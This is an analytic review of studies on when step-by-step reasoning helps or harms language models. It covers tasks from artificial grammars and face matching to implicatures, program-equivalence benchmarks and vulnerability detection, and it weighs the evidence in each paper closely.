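In 1990, the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, some participants spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did something else. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight faces that fit a similar description. According to *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), 38% of those who had written a description succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

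Later studies suggested that the effect was much smaller, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, ran two collections of replications with methods registered in advance. When participants described the robber straight after the video, they were 4 percentage points less likely to pick the right face than a control group. When they waited 20 minutes first, as in the original study, the gap was 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than in the original study and very sensitive to timing.

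The comparison with language models is loose. A witness has only a memory of the face, and writing a description may interfere with it, but a model can still process the picture while it writes its trace and when it answers. Also, if witnesses may decline to choose, describing a face could shift their criterion, making them more reluctant to pick anyone, without changing their sensitivity.

The limits of the effect fit the hypothesis better. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, psychologists have found verbal overshadowing with other things people perceive directly, but not with logic problems or with spoken statements, which are easy to put into words.

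Explaining something usually helps people learn it. Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), proposed that this is because explaining leads learners to look for unifying patterns. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), ran two experiments in which the pattern had exceptions. In one task, people sorted vehicles into two classes and received feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, but each vehicle's colour was unique, so a learner could get every answer right by memorising each colour's class. Participants who had to explain the classifications learned more slowly and made more errors, because they kept looking for a general rule.

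### One wrong letter in an artificial grammar

Liu and colleagues adapted six tasks that people do worse when they think in words, and tested models on them with and without a chain of thought. The task closest to a test of fine discrimination uses artificial grammars. People can often tell which strings of letters follow such a grammar without being able to say how they know. In a 1993 study, participants who had to put their knowledge into words did worse at this, although studies of similar instructions have had mixed results.

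Each grammar in the new experiment was a small diagram of six points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the start to the finish spelled a valid string. The model saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings were valid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Liu and colleagues made the invalid strings by changing one letter in a valid string, so to succeed the model had to detect a one-letter change in a string of up to eight letters. The experiment used 100 grammars with 44 test strings each, for a total of 4,400 problems.

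| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o lost more than 60% of its margin over guessing when it reasoned step by step. Most other models lost much less, partly because their margins were smaller to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

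The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Users could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so its score without reasoning is unknown. But a large drop also appears within a single model. On a subset of the same size, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned step by step.

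In one published trace, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters and rejected the new string DGBDQC, which is valid, for having six. Only six of the 15 examples had seven letters, and five had six. GPT-4o also listed which letters could appear in each position and found nothing wrong with DGBDQC. It mentioned that some examples contain pairs of letters such as "UM", but it didn't check the pairs of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC, all of which also occur in the examples.

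GPT-4o's focus on string length fits the hypothesis that a model will focus on features that are easy to name. But GPT-4o also miscounted, which a better reasoner would not have done. Liu and colleagues chose this trace to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes caused the loss.

A stricter criterion could also produce wrong rejections like this one. But if GPT-4o's sensitivity had stayed the same, its accuracy could have fallen to 64.4% only if it rejected about 70% of the valid strings and accepted almost none of the altered ones. Such an extreme bias seems unlikely, though the paper reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't rule it out.

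Liu and colleagues tried several ways to help GPT-4o reason better. In one, the model wrote five lines of thought and voted on the best, which raised its accuracy on the subset from 62.5% to 64.5%. In another, it was prompted to look at pairs of neighbouring letters and reached 68.4%. Both results were far below the 94.0% it achieved by answering directly. Simplifying the grammar removed the gap only once the grammar became trivial. With four points in the diagram, GPT-4o scored 83.7% directly and 66.5% with reasoning, and with three it scored 100% both ways.

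These grammars can be put into words, since anyone who had the diagram could write out all its rules. GPT-4o failed to work out the rules from 15 examples in a trace of at most 1,000 tokens. The results therefore show that reasoning can replace a good intuitive judgement with a poor explicit one, but a model that reasons more carefully might not have the same problem.

### Faces that fit the same description

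For the second task, Liu and colleagues generated 500 sets of face pictures. The model saw one picture and had to find the same person among five others. Everyone in a set had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description that used only those features would fit all of them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
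|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse with reasoning. We can learn little from the two InternVL2 models, because they often answered that every picture showed the same person and so scored below chance. In one failure, GPT-4o's reasoning trace shows it matching two faces by ear shape and hairstyle, even though everyone in the set had the same kind of hair.

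The follow-up experiments fit the hypothesis less well. In an easier version, the five people had different descriptions, so hair or age would often have been enough to find the match. If the loss came from faces being hard to describe, it should have shrunk. But with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% on 100 sets, more than twice the original loss. This suggests that something besides the limits of language also lowered accuracy, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the effect generalises.

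GPT-4o may have lost track of which picture was which while it wrote out its reasoning. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed it just two pictures and asked whether they were of the same person. Accuracy still fell from 72% to 62% with step-by-step reasoning, but a difference of 10 problems out of 100 is too small to be conclusive.

The way the pictures were made may have favoured direct judgement. The image generator produced the two matching pictures as halves of one image and made the wrong answers separately. The matching pair could therefore share subtle traits of lighting or rendering that a model can detect but would be unlikely to mention in a trace. A model relying on those traits would still be making a distinction that is hard to put into words, but it wouldn't be recognising a face.

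### A rule that covers eight cases in ten

The third task adapts the vehicle experiment. A model classified ten vehicles, one at a time, and was told the correct class after each guess. It repeated this with the same ten vehicles in a new order until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles" suggested a cold or a warm climate, which matched the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. Since the earlier answers stayed in the prompt, the model could get everything right from the second pass onwards by looking up the plate.

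| Model | Passes needed, direct | Passes needed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o did better with reasoning on the first pass, when there was nothing to look up. After that, it soon scored ten out of ten with direct judgement but levelled off at about eight with reasoning, which is the score from following the climate rule. This is the clearest sign in the paper that errors follow a simple rule, as the hypothesis predicts.

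But a licence plate is easy to put into words. In another version, Liu and colleagues replaced the plate with a feature that was always 0 for one class and 1 for the other, which gave the model a perfect rule even simpler than the climate rule. When judging directly, GPT-4o needed 1.84 passes on average to classify all ten vehicles correctly. With reasoning, it failed to do so within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

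GPT-4o may have preferred features that sound like sensible reasons, since a preference for the simplest rule doesn't fully explain its choices. Driving in jungles seems relevant to what kind of vehicle something is, while having a plate of type 0 does not. One of its traces included a guess that "Class A" might mean heavy commercial vehicles, an association from outside the task. A judge model could make the same mistake if the feature that separates two items doesn't sound like a reason to prefer either.

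A more specific prompt removed the loss. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate helped only a little, and with reasoning it succeeded in 11 of 30 trials. When told to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, after 3.6 passes on average. With both instructions, it got all ten vehicles right on the second pass in every trial, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o therefore still had the information and could use it in a trace once the prompt specified what to check. But this remedy helps only someone who already knows which feature matters, and a person who asks a model to compare two essays often doesn't.

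### The tasks where reasoning did no consistent harm

Reasoning did not consistently hurt models on the other three tasks. People get worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other if they first try to explain how both could be true. When models had to spot such contradictions in one set of statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. People also solve a puzzle about tilting cups of water better by imagining the movement, but reasoning made no significant difference to how any of the five models did on it.

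The last task is especially relevant to judging because it involves small differences of degree. A model read 80 statements about each of four apartments and chose the best one. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how good or bad each statement would seem to an average tenant, on a scale from −5 to 5. In the hardest sets, the best apartment led the next by an average of only 0.1 to 0.3 per statement. On 100 of these sets, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%, though GPT-4o slipped from 47% to 45%. (Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6%, but mainly because it often gave no answer.)

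A language model can therefore still judge a small difference of degree after reasoning step by step, and the reasoning can even help, if the difference is the sum of many points that are each easy to state. This might be true of two essays if one makes more good points than the other, but probably not if they differ in rhythm or tone.

Liu and colleagues suggest reasons for each exception, for instance that models know more formal logic than the people in the original study, and that they can reread the apartment statements instead of remembering them. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately. They did test whether human weaknesses predict where reasoning harms models. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected, and no sample had a larger average drop than their own 50 results. This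 comparison overstates the certainty, because those 50 results come from six tasks, and a few large effects are counted many times.

### Palindromes and letter counts in newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2024. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed et al., October 2026) tested eight newer open models on small tasks with letters, such as counting the characters in a word or deciding whether it reads the same backwards. The rules for these tasks are easy to state, so if the hypothesis above is right, reasoning should do no harm. Reasoning might well help, because models process text as tokens, and writing a word out letter by letter makes its spelling explicit.

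For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect of thinking on the palindrome task depended on how many worked examples were in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The reported statistics imply that, with four examples, the model judged 55 of the 800 strings correctly only when it answered directly, and two correctly only when it thought first. Without thinking, it recognised 91% of the palindromes and wrongly accepted one of the 400 other strings. With thinking, it recognised 77% and wrongly accepted none. Thinking may therefore have made the model more reluctant to say "yes", but there are too few false alarms to tell whether it also made the model worse at telling palindromes from other strings.

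It isn't clear why examples reversed the effect. Each example paired a question with a bare answer, which may have led the model to check less thoroughly, but the paper doesn't report the trace lengths for Qwen3.6-27B needed to test this. Thinking helped the same model count characters. With four examples, it got all 400 items right with thinking and 98% without.

Larni and colleagues also report a model that thinking didn't affect and one that it helped, but neither comparison is convincing. With four examples, Gemma4-31B had identical scores in both modes on four of the six tasks. The paper records an average of zero thinking tokens for it, so it may simply have answered without reasoning. (The count could also be faulty, since it is zero on most tasks for gpt-oss-20b, which ran only in thinking mode.)

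Turning thinking "off" for DeepSeek-R1-32B changed only how the software accounted for the reasoning trace, and the model still reasoned. It found the longest string in a list 99.8% of the time with thinking "on" and 43.3% with it "off", but the software couldn't parse about 38% of its "off" answers across all six tasks. Qwen3.6-27B is therefore the only useful comparison of thinking on and off, and its results on palindromes are mixed.

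### How thinking changes "some" and "or"

Another paper from October 2026 covers implicatures, which are conclusions that readers draw from a text although it doesn't state them. Suppose an inspection finds that all five bridges in a town are unsafe, and a summary states that some of them are. The summary is true in strict logic, because "some" means at least one, but most readers would conclude that the other bridges are safe. A judge has to notice this implicature to see that the summary is misleading.

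Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how thinking affects the way 40 open models and seven closed ones interpret "some" and "or". For example, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the everyday reading, and "no" is the literal one. Similarly, "tea or coffee" usually suggests not both. Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four moved the other way, and the rest showed no clear change or changed in only one question format.

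These are the changes for three models, in percentage points. A negative number means more literal answers, except in the last row, which shows changes in accuracy.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implies "not all" | −28.2 | −51.3 | −20.6 |
| "Or" implies "not both" | −36.4 | −46.5 | −18.8 |
| Scales of degree, such as "adequate" and "good" | +5.5 | +4.0 | +7.5 |
| Indirect answers to questions | +6.5 | +2.5 | +6.2 |

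The Qwen figures compare thinking on with thinking off, and the GPT-5 figures compare high effort with minimal effort. The gains on indirect answers here are too small to be conclusive, but Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers and 10.7 points on figurative language.

These gains are a problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. No formal rule gives the meaning of a metaphor, or establishes that "I wore gloves" can mean that someone left no fingerprints, yet thinking helped. "Some" and "or" are different because logic gives each a short, precise definition that competes with its everyday meaning. The vehicle task also had a plausible competing rule. Reasoning in words may therefore do the most harm when a neat but misleading criterion is available, whether or not the right one is hard to express.

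In most of these models, more reasoning removed the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all", whereas people seem to need more thought to reach it. Adults take longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and they reject it less often under time pressure, though psychologists dispute that this shows a need for more thought.

### A change of reading or a loss of sensitivity

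A more literal reading isn't necessarily an error, because both readings of "some" are legitimate. But one part of the study does have right answers. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had either checked every object or seen only part of the collection. A panel of annotators judged 24 of these scenarios and found "some" misleading if the speaker knew that all the objects fit the description, and acceptable if the speaker couldn't have known. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday reading 84.0 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. At high effort, the gap was 62.5 points, so more reasoning made the model less sensitive to what the speaker knew. Most of the other models hardly used this information.

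Another test points the other way. Kou and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on ImplicatureX, an existing benchmark that checks whether a model recognises an implicature and whether it notices when the context cancels one:

| | Recognises the implicature | Notices the cancellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 100.0% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Thinking stopped at 512 tokens | 89.9% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
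| Thinking without that limit | 65.2% | 94.2% | 79.7% |

Without thinking, the model found an implicature in almost every case. Thinking made it better at telling the two situations apart, and a moderate amount worked best. The benchmark has only 46 items of this kind, but the result shows why the fall in everyday readings isn't enough to show a loss of sensitivity.

The length of the trace also seems to matter. Kou and colleagues cut each trace off at several points and made the model answer. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after the full trace. In about two thirds of its traces, the model gave the everyday answer at some early point and the literal one at the end. Qwen3-32B became more literal without first shifting toward the everyday reading.

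Kou and colleagues then tried using the answer from the first 128 tokens for questions of this type. On new items, this raised the share of everyday readings from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a related DeepSeek model. Four other remedies, which they had registered in advance, failed their tests during development.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes or no, thinking raised its share of everyday readings by 19.2 points. Much of this rise was a preference for "yes", since thinking also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when Kou and colleagues left out the speaker's sentence. When the model instead chose whether "not all" must be true, may be true or false, or must be false, thinking lowered the share of everyday readings by 9.7 points.

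Qwen3-8B's results also reversed when the question was phrased so that "no" was the everyday answer, but thinking still made its answers more literal when it had three options. With three options, thinking made 21 of 24 open models more literal on at least one of the two words. However, that format itself invites a logical answer, because it asks whether one sentence follows from another. Exceptions to the shift toward literal readings include two current DeepSeek-V4 models, which chose the everyday reading of "some" 8.9 and 16.9 points more often with thinking on, although Kou and colleagues tested them only with yes-or-no questions.

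Training seems to determine much of this. When answering without reasoning, OLMo-3 gave "some" its everyday reading 75.6% of the time before it was fine-tuned on reasoning traces and 39.7% afterward. But the rate rose from 41.0% to 85.9% in a Qwen model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so learning to reason in words evidently doesn't have to make a model more literal.

Directing the trace to the right question also helps here, as it did with the licence plates. When Kou and colleagues began Qwen3.5-9B's trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its share of everyday readings rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above the 39.7% it gave without thinking. An opening sentence of the same length about careful, step-by-step reasoning raised the share to only 11.5%. The sentence about intention helped Qwen3-32B less, raising its share from 15.4% to 29.5%, compared with 65.4%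 without thinking.

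## Differences between programs, where reasoning can work out the answer

The rules of a programming language determine exactly what a program does with a given input, whereas the word "some" has two legitimate readings. A model can apply the language's rules one line at a time in its trace. Step-by-step reasoning should therefore be most useful when two programs look almost the same and the model has to follow the code to see how they differ.

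### Following one input through a changed operator

This Python function returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def maximum(a, b):
    if a >= b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

Suppose that two people edit its test. One writes `b <= a` and the other writes `a <= b`. Both have replaced ">=" with "<=", and the new tests contain the same symbols in a different order. This is what each version does when a is 5 and b is 3:

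| | Original | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | `a >= b` | `b <= a` | `a <= b` |
| With the numbers filled in | 5 >= 3, true | 3 <= 5, true | 5 <= 3, false |
| Result | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first edit doesn't change what the function returns, but the second makes it return the smaller number. To tell them apart, a model has to fill in the numbers, evaluate each test, choose a branch and read off the result. As with the dates in the bridge example, a model that reasons step by step can write down each result and use it in the next step, while a model that judges directly has to do all of this for both programs at once. Because two programs either behave alike or don't, sharpening does little harm here.

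Tracing reveals the difference only for some inputs, though. If a and b are both 4, all three versions return 4. Some edits change the result for very few inputs. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) gives the example of a Fibonacci function that returns 0 if `n <= 0`, and a variant that tests `n == 0` instead. The two agree whenever n is zero or more. When n is −1, the original returns 0, but the variant keeps calling itself with ever smaller numbers until Python stops it.

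One such input proves that two programs differ, but matching results, however many, don't prove that they always agree. To show that the first edit above is harmless, a trace needs a general argument that `b <= a` is true for exactly the same numbers as `a >= b`.

### Which of several edits changed the program

Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, tested models on edits like these. They took 418 short Python programs, each with its own tests, and had software apply one to five edits to each program. Five kinds of edit preserve what a program does:

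- renaming a variable
- swapping the two sides of a comparison, as in the first edit above
- inserting an assignment that the program never uses
- inserting a block that never runs
- rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop

Four kinds change it:

- reversing comparison operators, as in the second edit above
- exchanging plus with minus and times with divide
- exchanging "and" with "or"
- flipping a True or a False

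Every non-equivalent pair contains exactly one harmful edit and up to four harmless ones. The researchers generated 67,658 pairs and tested models on 4,500 of them, with 450 equivalent and 450 non-equivalent pairs for each number of edits.

In the detection task, the model decided whether two programs were equivalent. In the diagnosis task, it received one of the 2,250 non-equivalent pairs with a list of all nine kinds of edit, and had to name the one that changed the program's behaviour. Saghatchian and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a prompt that demanded only the answer, and another that asked it to think step by step first:

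| Number of edits | Detection, direct | Detection, with reasoning | Diagnosis, direct | Diagnosis, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.33% | 100.00% | 93.78% | 100.00% |
| 2 | 91.78% | 99.56% | 52.44% | 92.67% |
| 3 | 88.11% | 99.56% | 29.11% | 92.22% |
| 4 | 82.56% | 99.56% | 24.00% | 91.33% |
| 5 | 79.33% | 99.33% | 18.22% | 91.33% |
| All | 88.02% | 99.60% | 43.51% | 93.51% |

With one edit, reasoning could improve little on direct judgement. With more edits, direct judgement got steadily worse while reasoning stayed almost level, so the gain from reasoning in detection grew from 1.7 points to 20.0. In diagnosis, the gain grew from 6.2 points to 73.1.

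In diagnosis, the model's direct answers were right 94%, 52%, 29%, 24% and 18% of the time as the number of edits rose from one to five. These scores are close to the 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% expected from picking at random among the software's edits. This suggests that the model detected the edits but could not identify which one mattered, although a fixed preference for certain kinds of edit could produce similar figures. In a reasoning trace, the model can check each edit in turn, so a harmless edit just adds one more check.

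Diagnosis results are also better evidence of sensitivity than detection results. In detection, a direct judge that tended to answer "not equivalent" whenever it saw many edits would lose accuracy in the same way, and reasoning could help just by correcting that bias. We can't rule this out, because the paper doesn't report Qwen3's errors on equivalent and non-equivalent pairs separately. The diagnosis task avoids this bias because all its pairs are non-equivalent and it doesn't ask for a "yes" or "no".

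The direct judge does not seem to have misunderstood the task either, since adding a worked example to the prompt lowered its diagnosis score from 43.51% to 37.29%. The example barely changed the score with reasoning.

Qwen3-235B is the only model that Saghatchian and colleagues tested both ways. They tested four others only with reasoning and a worked example, so these figures can't show whether reasoning helped them:

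| Model | Detection | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.16% | 97.07% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% |

Writing a trace is not enough by itself. With five edits, Llama named the right one only 3.33% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It often chose a harmless edit instead, such as a renamed variable.

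GPT-4.1-nano mostly answered "not equivalent". It correctly classified 99.33% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones. The worked example in its prompt also had the answer "NO", but the model still recognised only 31.16% of equivalent pairs without the example. It named the responsible edit more often than Mistral did, so its poor detection score seems to reflect a strong answer bias more than a failure to identify the edits. Without a run in which the model answered directly, we can't tell whether reasoning increased or reduced that bias.

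Reasoning made much less difference when Qwen3-235B had to list every edit in the order the software applied them. Its score rose from 25.42% to 27.93%, and the entire gain came from pairs with one edit. Part of this task may be impossible, because the software names inserted variables using a hash, an arbitrary-looking number calculated from the program at that moment. Applying the same edits in a different order can therefore produce programs that differ only in that name, and a model cannot deduce the order from it.

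The edits in SCRBench are small, but many have large effects. Reversing "<" to ">" changes the result for most inputs, whereas changing "<" to "<=" matters only when two values are equal. The benchmark also treats a pair as equivalent if every edit is of a harmless kind and the program still passes its tests, which doesn't prove that the two programs always behave the same. Its results are therefore strong evidence that reasoning helps a model find the edit that matters among several, but weaker evidence that it helps with differences that appear only on rare inputs, like the −1 in the Fibonacci example.

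Even with reasoning, Qwen3-235B had the most trouble with comparison operators. It diagnosed 86.85% of the reversed comparisons and 99.77% of the exchanges of "and" with "or". This may be because a harmless edit that swaps the two sides of a comparison also changes the operator, so it can look like a harmful edit, as in the `maximum` function.

### Patches that look alike in a large codebase

In real software, an edit to a function often has consequences outside that function. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude models whether two patches (sets of edits to a codebase) written to fix the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. The models could search and read the whole codebase, but they could not run its code or tests.

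One pair of patches came from Django, a framework for building websites. Both were meant to print the last two digits of early years. One used a function called `format` and kept the last two characters of the result, while the other took the remainder after dividing the year by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give "76", and a model reasoning freely judged the patches equivalent. It had traced the input correctly but through the wrong function. The Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes.

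Ugare and Chandra's remedy is a template they call semi-formal reasoning. Before giving a verdict, the model has to write down what each patch changes, trace each test under both patches, and support any claimed difference with a specific test whose results would differ. Using the template on the Django pair, the model searched for the definition of `format` and found the problem.

On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% with free reasoning to 88.8%. The reported percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If that was the split, the model got 15 more equivalent pairs right but only three more non-equivalent ones, and most of the gain came from the model imagining fewer differences. Accuracy rose on both kinds, so the template did not just make the model more likely to answer "equivalent". The template also raised the average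 number of steps from 10 to 28, and some of the benefit may come from reading more code.

A second experiment varied how much code the models could see. They compared 200 patches written by another AI system with known correct patches:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two patches only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The patches and the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
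| Searching the codebase, free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Searching the codebase, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the codebase made almost no difference for Opus until the template required it to trace the tests. The template's gain of 6 points was 12 of the 200 patches. None of the four set-ups had the model judge without reasoning first, so the study shows that some ways of reasoning work better than others but doesn't measure how much reasoning adds.

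Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the errors that Opus still made with the template. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, despite the instructions. Sometimes it guessed the behaviour of an outside library from the names of its functions, because the source code wasn't available. In other cases, it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't affect any test. This last error resembles the case of the jammed finger, in which the trace contained the right detail but the verdict didn't reflect it.

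A longer trace can also lead to a more confident mistake. In a separate test with 15 questions about code, Opus used the template to trace five functions carefully, but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found. The template raised Opus's average score on those questions from 78.3% to 87.0%, but hardly changed Sonnet's. In a test of locating 90 bugs in Java projects, Sonnet did slightly worse with the template.

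### Planning the steps and carrying them out

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mostly with problems like these. Their meta-analysis collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers presented at three conferences that year. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

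They also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The models first wrote a formal plan, such as a short Python program for an arithmetic word problem. They then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step. In a third condition, ordinary software ran the plan. Having a plan accounted for little of the improvement on many of the datasets. Models usually had to work through the steps in writing to do well, and the software usually did better than the models.

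This explains why a trace helps when an operator has changed, since the plan is obvious and the judge only has to evaluate both programs. It also suggests that a judge should run the two programs if it can. Running `maximum(5, 3)` in each version gives a certain answer and takes almost no compute. Ugare and Chandra avoided running code because setting up a large project for testing can take a lot of resources, and a judge that only reads code could use fewer resources to give feedback when developers train coding models.

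Later work supports the finding about carrying out steps. In SCRBench, the benefit was greatest where the trace had the most edits to check. But two other conclusions from 2024 need qualifying. Sprague and colleagues found that the choice of prompt generally made little difference, whereas Ugare and Chandra's template cut errors on the difficult pairs from 37 to 19. The meta-analysis also covers models that reasoned only when prompted. Kou and colleagues have since found that thinking modes can help with figurative language and indirect answers, for which there is no agreed formal system.

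A problem can also be close to symbolic without reasoning helping much. The clearest example is the search for security flaws.

### Conflicting results on security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check on the length of a message. The patch may add only one line, so a vulnerable function and its patched version often form a minimal pair. Reasoning might help here as much as it does with a reversed operator, since the added line has definite consequences.

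Miceli Barone and colleagues found the opposite when they tested two small OpenAI models on two benchmarks. In PySecDB, the model judges whether a change to a Python project fixes a security flaw. In CodeXGLUE, it judges whether a piece of C or C++ code is vulnerable.

| | GPT-4o-mini, direct | GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning | GPT-4.1-nano, direct | GPT-4.1-nano, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
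| PySecDB | 82.43% | 73.55% | 83.20% | 78.74% |
| CodeXGLUE | 55.23% | 47.69% | 54.76% | 52.20% |

Miceli Barone and colleagues suggest that free reasoning gives a model more chances to abandon a correct first judgement. They didn't test this explanation, and they report only accuracy, which can't rule out that reasoning simply made the models more or less willing to answer "yes". The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the direct judge always gave its most probable answer while the reasoning judge wrote one randomly sampled trace, so an unlucky sample could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

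In another of their tests, reasoning helped one of the same models, GPT-4.1-nano. The test begins with a line of Python that swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that, for example, `len` prints text and `print` measures its length. The model then has to choose between two versions of a program, and the correct one looks wrong. GPT-4.1-nano chose correctly 2.80% of the time when it answered directly and 14.35% when it reasoned. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, but reasoning made the model slightly less likely to choose the familiar-looking code. GPT-4o-mini scored below 2% with or without reasoning.

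In an earlier paper, *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether functions were "buggy" and found opposite effects in different programming languages. In what they called chain-of-thought prompting, they first asked the model to describe the code's purpose, then asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The model didn't trace any input through the code.

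| | Vulnerable functions caught | Safe functions passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, direct | 957 of 1,171 | 556 of 917 | 72.5% |
| Java, description first | 1,089 of 1,171 | 375 of 917 | 70.1% |
| C/C++, direct | 1,009 of 1,015 | 2 of 922 | 52.2% |
| C/C++, description first | 988 of 1,015 | 447 of 922 | 74.1% |

The loss in Java came from GPT-4's greater tendency to answer "yes" on a test where it already did so too often. It caught more vulnerable functions but also raised more false alarms, and its sensitivity ($d'$) rose slightly, from 1.17 to 1.25.

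When asked directly, the model called almost all C and C++ functions buggy, so it was already of little use for telling safe functions from vulnerable ones. In the two-step conversation, where it described the code and then judged it, the model recognised nearly half of the safe functions and still caught almost all the vulnerable ones. The description itself may not explain the improvement, because accuracy in C and C++ never rose above 53.1% when Zhang and colleagues instead put a summary of the code into a single prompt.

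GPT-4's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the prompt asked whether the C and C++ code was "correct" instead of "buggy", the model caught only 138 of the 1,015 vulnerable functions and accepted 784 of the 922 safe ones. A change in the form of the conversation could have had a similar effect, so the large gain is weak evidence that reasoning helps.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

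The most detailed comparison used minimal pairs. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five small open models on vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions. They trained each model once to give only a verdict and once to write a trace first. The models saw one function at a time. This table shows how often they called each kind of function vulnerable:

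| Model | Vulnerable, direct | Patched, direct | Vulnerable, with reasoning | Patched, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.41% | 62.48% | 49.30% | 42.95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.41% | 61.05% | 53.87% | 47.32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.65% | 67.62% | 59.84% | 53.95% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 73.45% | 68.28% | 46.31% | 40.54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 56.73% | 45.75% | 52.80% | 49.67% |

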